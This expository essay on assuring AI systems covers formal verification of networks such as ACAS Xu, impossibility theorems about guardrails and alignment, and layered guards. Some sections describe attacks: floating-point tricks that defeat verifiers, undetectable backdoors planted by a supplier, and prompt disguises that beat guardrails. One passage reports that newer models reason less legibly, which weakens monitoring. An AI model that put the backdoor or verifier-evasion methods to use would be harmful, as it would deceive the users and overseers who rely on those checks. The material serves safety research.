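The lack of a specification is the closest of the five failures to a failure in principle, because faster computers and better verifiers would not help. "Pedestrian" means what people take it to mean, and people may disagree about a child on a scooter or someone's reflection in a shop window. Ordinary software often lacks a specification too. Yang and colleagues attribute many compiler bugs to safety conditions that nobody had written down precisely, if at all. But given enough time, people can write those conditions down,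 as CompCert's developers did.

One way around the problem is to write the requirement in terms of the scene rather than the image, for example that the output must be "pedestrian" whenever a person stands on the road within 50 metres of the camera. This is fairly precise, but to prove that the system meets it, engineers would need a model that turns every such scene into pixels, including every kind of coat, rain on the lens and low sun. Most of the assessor's doubt would then be about that model.

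Engineers can also specify only part of the task. Bloomfield and Rushby mention work that verifies some aspects of perception, notably finding the lanes on a road, but add that there are ways to find lanes without machine learning. Engineers can often program a task directly if they can define it well enough to prove that a system does it correctly.

Engineers can have a good reason to use a neural network even when they already have a specification. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system began as a very large table of what to do in each situation. This table was the specification, and engineers trained networks to reproduce it in much less memory.

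### Small regions around chosen pictures

Without a definition of a pedestrian, researchers usually prove local robustness, which means the model's answer stays the same for all pictures within a small distance of a given one. Bloomfield and Rushby object that "robustness is not the topic we really care about", since a car needs accurate perception. They add that the methods for proving robustness have not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector.

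No number of local proofs can add up to a proof for all pictures. Suppose a picture of a street with a pedestrian fades into one of the same street without the pedestrian, in steps smaller than the proved distance. If the network's answer were stable around every picture in the series, it would be the same at both ends. A network can therefore be robust everywhere only if it always gives the same answer. Jia and Rinard (2020) prove a closely related result in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They show that if a continuous network is robust for some picture but doesn't give every picture the same answer, there are pictures for which it is robust by as narrow a margin as you like. Somebody has to decide where in the series the answer may change, which again requires a definition of a pedestrian.

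Even if people could agree on this and wanted proofs only for realistic pictures, computing time would be an obstacle. If street scenes varied in just 20 independent ways, such as the light, the distance and the person's posture, and ten regions were enough to cover each, there would be $10^{20}$ regions to prove. At one second per proof, that would take about 3 trillion years. Larger regions would reduce the number, but a verifier's bounds get looser as a region grows, so it returns "unknown" more often.

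A small control network doesn't have this problem. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. A verifier can cover all or a large part of each number's range, splitting the region into smaller ones where necessary.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The processor runs whatever the compiler produced, so a proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translated the code correctly. Yang and colleagues point out that a faulty compiler could undermine even Airbus's verification of its flight-control software. CompCert largely closes this gap for C programs. The arithmetic in neural networks creates a further gap.

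Verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, whereas a computer rounds after every step. The common single-precision format stores 24 binary digits, so $2^{24}+1$ doesn't fit and becomes $2^{24}$. In this format,

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

In floating-point arithmetic, adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a different total. A network adds millions of numbers, and parallel hardware may not add them in the same order each time.

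Jia and Rinard used rounding to defeat a verifier that was supposed to be exact. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken a picture until the verifier can only just prove that the answer is stable around it.
2. Find the picture within the proved region for which the network's answer is closest to changing.
3. Nudge the pixels of that picture at random, by about two ten-millionths at a time, until rounding tips the answer over.

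Researchers found pictures that violated the proven guarantee under several standard ways of running the same network. The pictures they started from lay at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so an ordinary picture would rarely lead to a violation. However, the proof was supposed to hold for every picture in the region, including those an attacker picks.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can make the gap as wide as they want. In outline, the attacker builds into the network a sum like the one above that controls a switch. In exact arithmetic the total is 1 and the network behaves well. On a computer that adds in a different order, the total is 0 and the network swaps its two answers for most inputs. Every verifier they tested failed to detect these networks. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because it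 describes the ideal network more exactly without describing the deployed one any better.

This failure is specific to present tools, and engineers know how to repair it with *fixed-point arithmetic*, which stores every number as a whole multiple of some small step, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, provided that the total fits in the available space, and the rounding error in multiplication has a known limit. Szász and colleagues identify fixed-point arithmetic as a way to obtain proofs that hold for the deployed network, and Jia and Rinard likewise recommend networks with coarsely rounded weights. Engineers would have to convert the network before verifying it, and the converted version may be slightly less accurate.

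A user of a language model that runs on somebody else's computers can't even be sure which network answered. A routing service might substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker might alter the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a cryptographic method that lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times, which is too much for everyday use but might be acceptable for an occasional audit. The method identifies the model that answered but doesn't establish whether that model has any useful property.

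### From a network to an aircraft

Each ACAS Xu network scores five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right. A typical property in the verification literature is that the advice is never "no turn needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Verifiers have proved this for most of the 45 networks.

The property covers only the network's advice at a single moment, so a network can satisfy it at every moment and still allow a collision. If the advice alternated between "left" and "right" every second as another aircraft approached, each output would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the collision. Engineers call a check of a single output *open-loop*. In a *closed-loop* analysis, they follow how the advice moves the aircraft, how that movement changes the network's next input, and so on.

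Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from the cells in which the aircraft collide, to find which earlier cells could lead there if the aircraft followed the networks' advice. Where this failed to rule out a collision, they made the cells smaller and tried again. They eventually found encounters in which the aircraft also collided when following the original networks' advice, without any division into cells.

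The analysis found collisions even though it assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. These assumptions strengthen the conclusion, because a system that fails under ideal conditions can't be safe in general. If the analysis had found no collisions, the same assumptions would have weakened the result, since real intruders turn and real sensors make errors. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the finding doesn't apply to later versions.

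Verifying the whole loop is therefore possible in principle, at least for a system this small. It takes more work than checking one output and requires a model of how the aircraft moves. Conventional software has the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby note that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that all work as required, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as one example.

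For systems that perceive their surroundings, nobody has a satisfactory model of the loop. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next few seconds its sensors classified her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle, unknown, and a bicycle again, and the software that combined their results never correctly predicted her path. A proof that each sensor detects people would not have saved her. Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's method of combining sensors particularly poor and say that engineers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to assure those either.

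### What reviewers can see

In a good program, reviewers can say what each line is for. Sadalski and colleagues enforce this with a test that maps every line of a program's logic to a statement in its proof. One of the algorithms they treat, speculative sampling, makes language models faster. A small model proposes the next word $x$ with probability $q(x)$, and the large model, which would have chosen it with probability $p(x)$, accepts it with probability $p(x)/q(x)$, or always if that is more than 1. After a rejection, the algorithm draws a replacement from the words that the small model proposes too rarely, in proportion to the shortfall. The chance that $x$ comes out is then

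$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \big[p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))\big] = p(x),$$

where the first term comes from acceptances and the bracket from replacements. The faster system behaves exactly like the large model, and a reader can see why. This holds for any pair of models that share a vocabulary, so it implies nothing about what either has learned. If the large model gives dangerous advice once in 100 answers, so will the faster system.

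Nobody can draw up a similar map for the weights inside the large model. Even in tiny transformers, Gross and colleagues found many small irregularities with no evident purpose. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking it down into interpretable components (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

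As a substitute for this kind of understanding, reviewers can read the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, but this is also becoming less useful. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

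Two teams' priorities don't show that full understanding is impossible. Lindsey attributes the change partly to the urgent need to monitor and investigate present models, and an easier route to understanding may still be found. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that the units inside language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's evidence. Removing the weakest 92 percent of unit activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 percent, most units had a single identifiable role, and automatically written explanations helped to predict when a unit would be active.

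If this holds for the leading companies' models, it would make inspection far more practical, but it would not yet show that the rest of the network is harmless. On a typical loss of 2, a rise of 2.9 percent is 0.058. This could come from a negligible change to every word, or from one word in 100 becoming about 330 times less probable. A reviewer needs to know which happened to judge whether the weak activations ever matter, and can't determine that from the average.

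A stronger reply is that a verifier's proof is valid whether or not anyone understands the network. If the proof shows that the network meets a specification covering everything that could do harm, for every input, then superfluous parts of the network can't cause a failure, whatever they are for. This works when the output is one of five pieces of advice. But a language model can produce any text, and no specification comes close to covering everything harmful that text might contain, so reviewers have to rely on their understanding of the network for whatever the specification leaves out. They don't yet understand these models well enough to do that, and whether they ever can is an open question.

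### Where most of the premises hold

Suppose engineers improved the ACAS Xu networks until a closed-loop analysis found no collisions. They could write the specification as a formula, since "the aircraft stay at least so many metres apart" refers only to positions. The proof could cover the full range of all five inputs, and fixed-point arithmetic would ensure that it applied to the network on board. Because the networks have so few possible outputs, hidden behaviour could do little harm.

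The remaining doubt would mostly be about whether the model of flight is right about how quickly the aircraft turns, how wrong its sensors can be and what the other pilot might do. Engineers face the same questions with a conventional autopilot and know how to investigate them. An assessor might then reasonably be 95 percent confident that the system has no faults that matter. If she assumes the worst about the other 5 percent and then sees 1,000 realistic simulated encounters without a failure, the chance of failure in the next one is at most about 2 in 100,000. If she had instead started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, her estimate after the same encounters would have been about 1 in 1,000.

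## Are some guarantees impossible in principle?

A strong guarantee was possible for the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs and five possible outputs. Several authors argue from theorems in logic and computer science that such a guarantee is impossible for more general AI systems. Most of these theorems are correct, but people often cite them in support of claims they don't prove.

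### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do. As *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out, the theorem concerns what a program does, not how it is written. A procedure can decide whether any given program has fewer than 100 lines, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever print a password.

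The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can predict for every program whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. Suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it ever prints a password. Someone could then take any program, remove its print commands and add a final line that prints a password. The new program would print one exactly when the original would have stopped, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

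These impossibility results apply only to methods that must work for every program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving something about one particular program, as CompCert's developers did for a compiler that accepts infinitely many inputs. It also allows a sound checker that sometimes answers "unknown", as neural network verifiers do. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states the limit accurately, because a rulebook that misses some safe programs can still certify many others.

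The theorem does not rule out guarantees for a fixed network with finitely many possible inputs. A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has about $10^{120{,}000}$ possible versions. In principle, someone could run the network on each one, and every run would end. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that feed-forward networks always stop, so their alignment is decidable, though intractable.

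An AI agent is different because it works in a loop, where the model's output becomes part of its next input. It may also store notes in files or write and run programs. If nothing limits the number of rounds or the storage, no procedure can decide the behaviour of every such agent. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network whose layers are only four units wide can carry out any computation if its output is repeatedly fed back in. Checking a single pass is NP-complete, so it is still decidable, and the same is true of a fixed number of passes because they are equivalent to one deeper network.

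The undecidability result for unlimited loops holds only with exact arithmetic. With four 32-bit numbers, the loop has at most $2^{128}$ states, so it must eventually repeat itself. This makes the question decidable, though no computer could go through that many states. Engineers can make any agent's behaviour decidable by limiting its rounds and storage, but checking it may still take a lot of computation.

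Rice's theorem has a more practical consequence for agents that write programs. A gatekeeper that checks each program before the agent runs it can't decide every case correctly, because it may receive any program. But it can refuse every program it can't prove harmless. It will then reject some harmless programs, but it won't have to let a harmful one through.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation. The undecidability result concerns a whole class of systems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* adds, based on Gödel's work, that some systems may be safe even though their safety can't be proved from a given set of axioms. Neither the undecidability result nor the argument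 from Gödel shows that the particular system an engineer builds can't be proved safe, and she can choose one whose safety she knows how to prove.

### The NIST announcement

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the filters, rules and other checks that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. The trade press stated the result more strongly, as in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

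The proof is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by Apostol Vassilev (2025), a NIST scientist. It adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Vassilev's main theorem is that for any checker of a policy, there is a truth about the forbidden prompts that the checker can't verify, whatever proof it is given. He assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. He also needs infinitely many forbidden prompts, which he gets by adding irrelevant text to a forbidden request. For example, the request is still forbidden when it follows a question about the weather and the words "Ignore this."

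The unverifiable truth has the form "every program that prints the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". The argument runs as follows:

1. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for all but finitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose that the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. Write a program that searches through all prompts and all proofs until it finds such a case, then prints that prompt.
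3. This program has a fixed part plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the fixed part takes 100,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the total is about 100,020 bits.
4. So a program much shorter than $n$ bits prints the prompt, and the statement that the checker verified is false. The checker can therefore never verify it for any prompt.

This is a valid argument about the length of programs, but a guardrail never has to prove how long a program must be to print a prompt. It has to recognise whether the prompt is harmful, which is a different question. Consider a guardrail that admits 100 approved prompts and blocks everything else. Vassilev's proof applies to it unchanged, yet no forbidden prompt gets through. His further conclusion, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, therefore doesn't follow from the theorem. (He even defines the forbidden set as the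 prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".)

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. One of its two cases is trivial, because if short programs can print every forbidden prompt, his statement is false for all of them, and the checker fails to verify it only because a false statement can't be proved. Since there are finitely many prompts, a complete list of the forbidden ones is possible in principle, though far too long to write down.

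Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a cleaner version. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a record $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that for large enough $n$, no sound verifier can prove the combined statement

$$x \text{ complies with the policy} \quad\text{and}\quad K(x) > n.$$

He concludes that no verifier can certify all complex records that comply, but this leaves out half of the statement to be proved, which is that the record is complex. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 30 miles per hour and each record contains the car's speed along with thousands of sensor readings. A verifier can read the speed and certify every compliant record, however complex. It can't prove that the record is complex, but certifying compliance doesn't require that.

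Other impossibility proofs about AI have had the same reception. Web Directions, which runs events for web professionals, complains about headlines that describe hallucination as mathematically inevitable. The proof behind them defines hallucination so broadly that the definition also covers a pocket calculator. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) is more careful and presents its comparison with Gödel only as a historical analogy.

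NIST concludes that developers should search constantly for new hostile prompts, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The advice is sensible, but the case for it is empirical. Vassilev lists many ways to disguise a request, including poetry, role-play and pictures made of text symbols, and cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. Assessors would also have to keep retesting as developers update the guardrails.

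Even a correct proof that some prompt defeats every practical guardrail would show only that no practical guardrail is perfect. It would not establish the failure rate, which depends on how often people find and use such prompts.

### Behaviour that no test will find

Tests and inspection face a more serious limit if the assessor can't trust whoever trained the model. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when someone alters the input in a secret way. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can add one to any model so that no test of its inputs and outputs will reveal it in a practical amount of time. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, for example that nobody can feasibly forge a digital signature.

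A stronger result holds for certain fairly simple training methods. Even someone with all the weights and training data can't tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. The supplier can use the agreed training method and data, and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. The proof is specific to these methods and doesn't automatically extend to large language models. It also concerns deliberate sabotage, and gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such behaviour by accident.

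The stronger result also limits formal verification. A sound verifier never certifies that a backdoored model is free of backdoors, so a fast one that could certify honest models would distinguish the two, which the theorem shows is impossible. For these training methods, every fast, sound verifier must therefore return "unknown" for nearly all honest models too.

Ordinary tests remain useful against accidental failures. After 4,603 passes, an assessor can still claim a pfd below one in 1,000 for inputs that arrive by chance, because such inputs will almost never contain the secret alteration. But someone who knows the secret can make the model fail every time, so the tests put no limit on the failure rate under attack. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the supplier is honest, her 1 percent doubt will remain however many tests she runs. To reduce it, she needs evidence about how the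 supplier trained the model. Checking the method and the data isn't enough, since the supplier could have chosen the random numbers used in training.

Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues replied to the original result in 2025 with *Oblivious Defense in ML Models: Backdoor Removal Without Detection*. Their idea is that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, if the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. Suppose that the correct answer $f(x)$ is linear, so that $f(x+r) = f(x) + f(r)$, and that the numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. To get the answer for a suspicious input $x$:

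1. Pick a random $r$.
2. Run the model on $x + r$ and on $r$. Each of these inputs looks completely random on its own, so any secret alteration in $x$ has disappeared.
3. Subtract the second answer from the first to get $f(x)$.

If the model is wrong on 1 percent of random inputs, this method fails at most 2 percent of the time. A majority vote over five attempts fails less than once in 10,000 times, even if the attacker chose $x$. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for recognising pedestrians or giving medical advice. Randomised smoothing requires less, because its certificate holds for any network, including a sabotaged one, but it covers only small changes to the input.

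### Systems that change themselves

A system that modifies its own weights needs a new safety claim after every change. If a gate checks each proposed change and lets through one in 1,000 unsafe changes, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through after 1,000 unsafe proposals. The gate therefore has to become stricter over time, and may then reject most good changes too.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turned this into a theorem. At step $n$, let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change and $t_n$ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of all the $\delta_n$ to be finite, so that the total risk stays bounded, and the sum of all the $t_n$ to be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting good changes. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in whatever the gate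 measures, then

$$t_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the overlap and $\beta$ is below 1. If $\beta$ is 2/3 and $\delta_n$ falls as $1/n^2$, then $t_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^{4/3}$, which has a finite sum. The system eventually stops improving. Scrivens notes that the theorem can fail if the gate tightens very slowly, but the cost is still high over any long run. When the measurements for safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves one width apart, and the gate may accept only one unsafe change in a million, it accepts about 87 of a million safe ones.

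Scrivens calls gates of this kind classifiers and proposes a verifier instead. The verifier starts from weights already verified as safe, with a safety margin $m$. If changing the weights by a distance $d$ uses up at most $Ld$ of the margin, then all weights within a distance $m/L$ of the starting weights are safe. The verifier accepts exactly those weights, so it never accepts an unsafe change.

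But this verifier also accepts or rejects each change according to a measurement, in this case the change's distance from the starting point. It escapes the theorem because no change within the accepted distance is unsafe, so the overlap that the theorem assumes is absent. The important difference between gates is whether their measurements can separate some safe changes from all unsafe ones, and the labels "classifier" and "verifier" obscure this.

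The verifier can accept infinitely many proposals, but the system can never move further than $m/L$ from its starting point. Scrivens calculated how many training steps fit within that distance for four transformer designs, and found only about 12 for the smallest and 2 for the largest. The system can go further only if someone verifies a new starting point, which Scrivens assumes takes a lot of resources.

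The experiment on GPT-2, an early language model, also tested little of what an assessor would call safety. Scrivens counted a change as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes within the permitted distance passed, which shows only that the failure rate is below about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Outside that distance, 92 of 100 changes were also safe, and the verifier would have rejected them. The guarantee for this model also depended on an estimated value of $L$. The preprint gives a good reason to distrust a gate that makes a fixed share of mistakes, but it doesn't show that safe self-improvement is impossible or that anyone can yet verify it for a useful system.

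### Impossible, unaffordable or unknown

People who call a guarantee impossible may mean that no method can exist, that any method would need too many resources, or that nobody knows a method. Only a theorem can establish that no method can exist, and such theorems usually concern guarantees that must hold in every case, a requirement engineers can drop. For example, no algorithm can decide the behaviour of every program, and no method, including conformal prediction, can guarantee useful coverage on every input for every source of data. Faster computers won't change either result, but a narrower claim about a particular system may still be provable.

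Running a network on all possible pictures would take too much computation, and so would finding a well-hidden backdoor. These limits depend on what computers and algorithms can do, and some of them can change. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used an AI model to prove security properties of ordinary software on a scale that almost no one could previously afford. The limit on finding backdoors may be firmer, but it depends on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

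Nobody knows how to show that a large language model never gives dangerous help. No theorem rules this out for every possible model, but nobody can write the specification it would require.

An assessor who has to decide this year gets no evidence in any of these cases, so her doubt is equally large in all of them. The distinction matters more to regulators. They can demand evidence that is expensive but obtainable, and expect developers to pay for it or build something simpler. If they demand a proof that nobody knows how to produce, they effectively ban the system, and they should decide openly whether they want a ban.

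## How can a system be assured if its learned part cannot be?

A regulator who can't get a proof about a learned model can still allow its use, without trusting it, if engineers build the rest of the system so that the model's failures do little harm. Engineers did something similar at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a simple hardware system backed up software whose reliability experts couldn't agree on.

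### How much credit the model gets

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two views of systems with learned parts. In the *dependability* view, which they favour, assurance requires people to understand how a component works, and nobody understands a large network well enough. Engineers should therefore expect the network to fail and surround it with simpler components that limit the damage. In the *trustworthiness* view, careful training, testing and analysis can justify claims about the network itself. Several groups developing self-driving cars take this approach and propose to list the hazards, collect training data that covers all of them, and train the perception system with well-regarded tools.

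*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) contrasts "safe use of AI" with "safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby consider the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and want engineers to work on the surrounding system. But they accept that both views have merit and that most real designs fall between them, depending on how much credit the safety case gives the model. If the target is a probability of failure on demand of one in 100,000, an assessor who gives the model no credit has to show that the guard alone meets it. If she instead accepts test results showing that the model fails at most once in 1,000 demands, she may need much less from the guard.

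A guard checks each action as the system runs and steps in if the action would break a safety rule. This is easier than proving beforehand that the model will never break the rule. For example, an unmanned aircraft with a learned pilot may be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can compare its position with the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Engineers can assure both conventional systems without knowing why the learned pilot steered toward the boundary.

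### Multiplying two small numbers

Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much a simple second channel adds. They consider a reactor with two protection channels, either of which can shut it down. Channel A is complicated and has a pfd of $p_A$. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, and $p_B$ is the probability that it isn't. (One can think of $p_B$ as the share of imperfect programs among all those that comparable engineers might have written for the same task.)

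1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect, and this doesn't change from one demand to the next. If we know $p_A$ and $p_B$, A's failure on a particular demand therefore tells us nothing about whether B is imperfect, and we can multiply:

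$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A\, p_B.$$

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has one chance in 100 of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Showing this with 99 percent confidence by testing alone would take about 460,000 failure-free tests, whereas showing A's figure takes only 4,603. The formula is also a case of the earlier bound with a cap, in which the assessor claims that B never fails, her doubt about that claim is $p_B$, and A limits the system's failure rate if she is wrong.

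An assessor can't find the probability that both channels fail by multiplying their individual probabilities of failure on demand (pfds). Suppose that 1 percent of demands are hard, that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each channel has a pfd of one in 1,000, and the product is one in a million. But even if the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$ of all demands, or one in 10,000. One channel's failure is a sign that the demand was hard, which makes the other's failure more likely.

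So the second figure has to be a probability of imperfection, which is credible only for a simple component that engineers can verify. To put $p_B$ at one in 100, the assessor must be 99 percent sure that no demand exists on which B would fail. At Sizewell B, the primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and nobody thought it could plausibly be called perfect, but the secondary system was simple enough that someone might have made that claim. For software, Littlewood and Rushby would want a precise specification, a machine-checked proof and tests without a failure. With all of these, they think $p_B$ could be as low as one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000. Most of the remaining doubt would be about mistakes in the specification and gaps between the proof and the running program.

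A road-sign classifier that has misread one picture is certainly imperfect. If it served as channel B, $p_B$ would be 1 and the bound would be no better than A's pfd. A learned model can therefore hardly ever serve as channel B, but it can serve as channel A, because testers can measure its failure rate without understanding how it works.

A second channel can also shut the plant down when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby include such false alarms in the total risk. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years and missing one costs £10 billion. Adding B reduces the expected loss from £1 million a year to £10,000. If B also causes one needless shutdown a year, at a cost of £2 million, the owners lose money by installing it. They may still want it because lives are at stake, but the false alarms will give them a reason to weaken B or switch it off.

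### When both figures are wrong together

We multiplied $p_A$ and $p_B$ as if we knew them. But an assessor has only beliefs about them, and whatever makes one figure wrong may make the other wrong too. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company's engineers are careless. If they are, $p_A$ is 0.01 and $p_B$ is 0.1. If they aren't, both are practically zero. Her averages are then one in 1,000 and one in 100, as before. But the system's failure probability is $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1$, or one in 10,000, which is ten times the product of the averages.

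Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting all the dependence into a third number, $C$, the probability of a fault that affects both channels. An example is a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. They assume that both channels always fail if there is such a fault, so

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are her average values for the two figures when no such fault exists. With $C$ at one in 100,000, the example's bound doubles to about two in 100,000. Improving either channel can't bring it below $C$. Littlewood and Rushby think one in 100,000 is about as low as an assessor can credibly go, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for faults common to several channels. They acknowledge that this leaves aviation's target of $10^{-9}$ out of reach. One could take that as a weakness of their method or as a reason to distrust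 such extreme claims.

They also argue that common faults are the only likely source of dependence, but the careless engineers are a counterexample. The engineers make both figures worse without making either channel certain to fail. To cover this case, $C$ would have to be about nine in 100,000. For a learned model with a guard, the hazard list is another likely source of dependence. If nobody thought of a child on a sledge, the training pictures may not include one and the guard may have no rule for it.

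### Guards that have to see

A guard for a self-driving car can simulate each planned manoeuvre and block any that would hit something. The calculation is ordinary physics, and engineers can assure it. But the guard needs the position of every object nearby, and it usually gets this from the same learned perception system as the rest of the car. If that system misses a pedestrian, the car may plan a manoeuvre that would hit them, and the guard will allow it because its calculation, though correct, leaves the pedestrian out.

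Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider automatic emergency braking as a guard that avoids this problem. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, without identifying it, and a conventional controller applies the brakes if the gap gets too short. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs

$$\frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 56 \text{ metres}$$

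to stop. They think engineers could strongly assure such a system within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour.

Automatic emergency braking is a crude guard. It may brake hard for something harmless, or when the car was about to steer round the obstacle, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. It also does nothing about most other kinds of accident. One classification of 5.9 million crashes in the United States has 37 categories, and in tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems were not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions.

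If the guard covers only a fraction $g$ of the situations in which the learned driver fails, the bound becomes

$$(1-g)\,p_A + g\,p_A\,p_B.$$

With $p_A$ at one in 1,000, $p_B$ at one in 100 and 90 percent coverage, this is about 11 in 100,000, or about 11 times as high as with full coverage. Almost all of it comes from situations the guard doesn't cover, so making the guard more reliable would barely help.

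To make a crude guard tolerable, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a third layer with its own learned perception. Suppose the main system detects a cardboard box ahead and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. The middle layer can't identify the object either, but it detects it earlier and can change lanes before the brake acts. Nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system corrects most problems before the shutdown system has to act. Modest evidence for the middle layer is enough because it only has to make emergency stops rare. But with only modest evidence behind it, the layer can provide only modest assurance in situations the emergency brake doesn't cover.

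Two learned perception systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to assume this, because nobody can feasibly test for independence at that level and some scenes are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a car driven by a person knocked a pedestrian under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this accident.

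In the longer term they hope for a perception system that predicts what its sensors should detect next and treats a large error as a warning. If a car that was visible a moment ago vanishes, for instance, the system might infer that a white lorry it failed to detect is now blocking the view. They expect this to provide only weak assurance for the learned parts. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus with its own fenced track has much less to recognise than one that shares the road.

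### A language assistant

A guard needs a rule and a way to tell whether an action would break it. Both are available for some harms. For example, a few lines of conventional code can stop a travel-booking assistant from spending more than £500. Restricting an assistant to one purpose also helps. A medical assistant doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its makers can block the whole topic.

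The text it writes is much harder to guard, because nobody can write a rule that picks out harmful advice. The same specification problem prevented a proof about pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby describe correctness in such tasks as a matter of "I know it when I see it". They still propose external checking, but concede that the checker will probably have to use AI as well.

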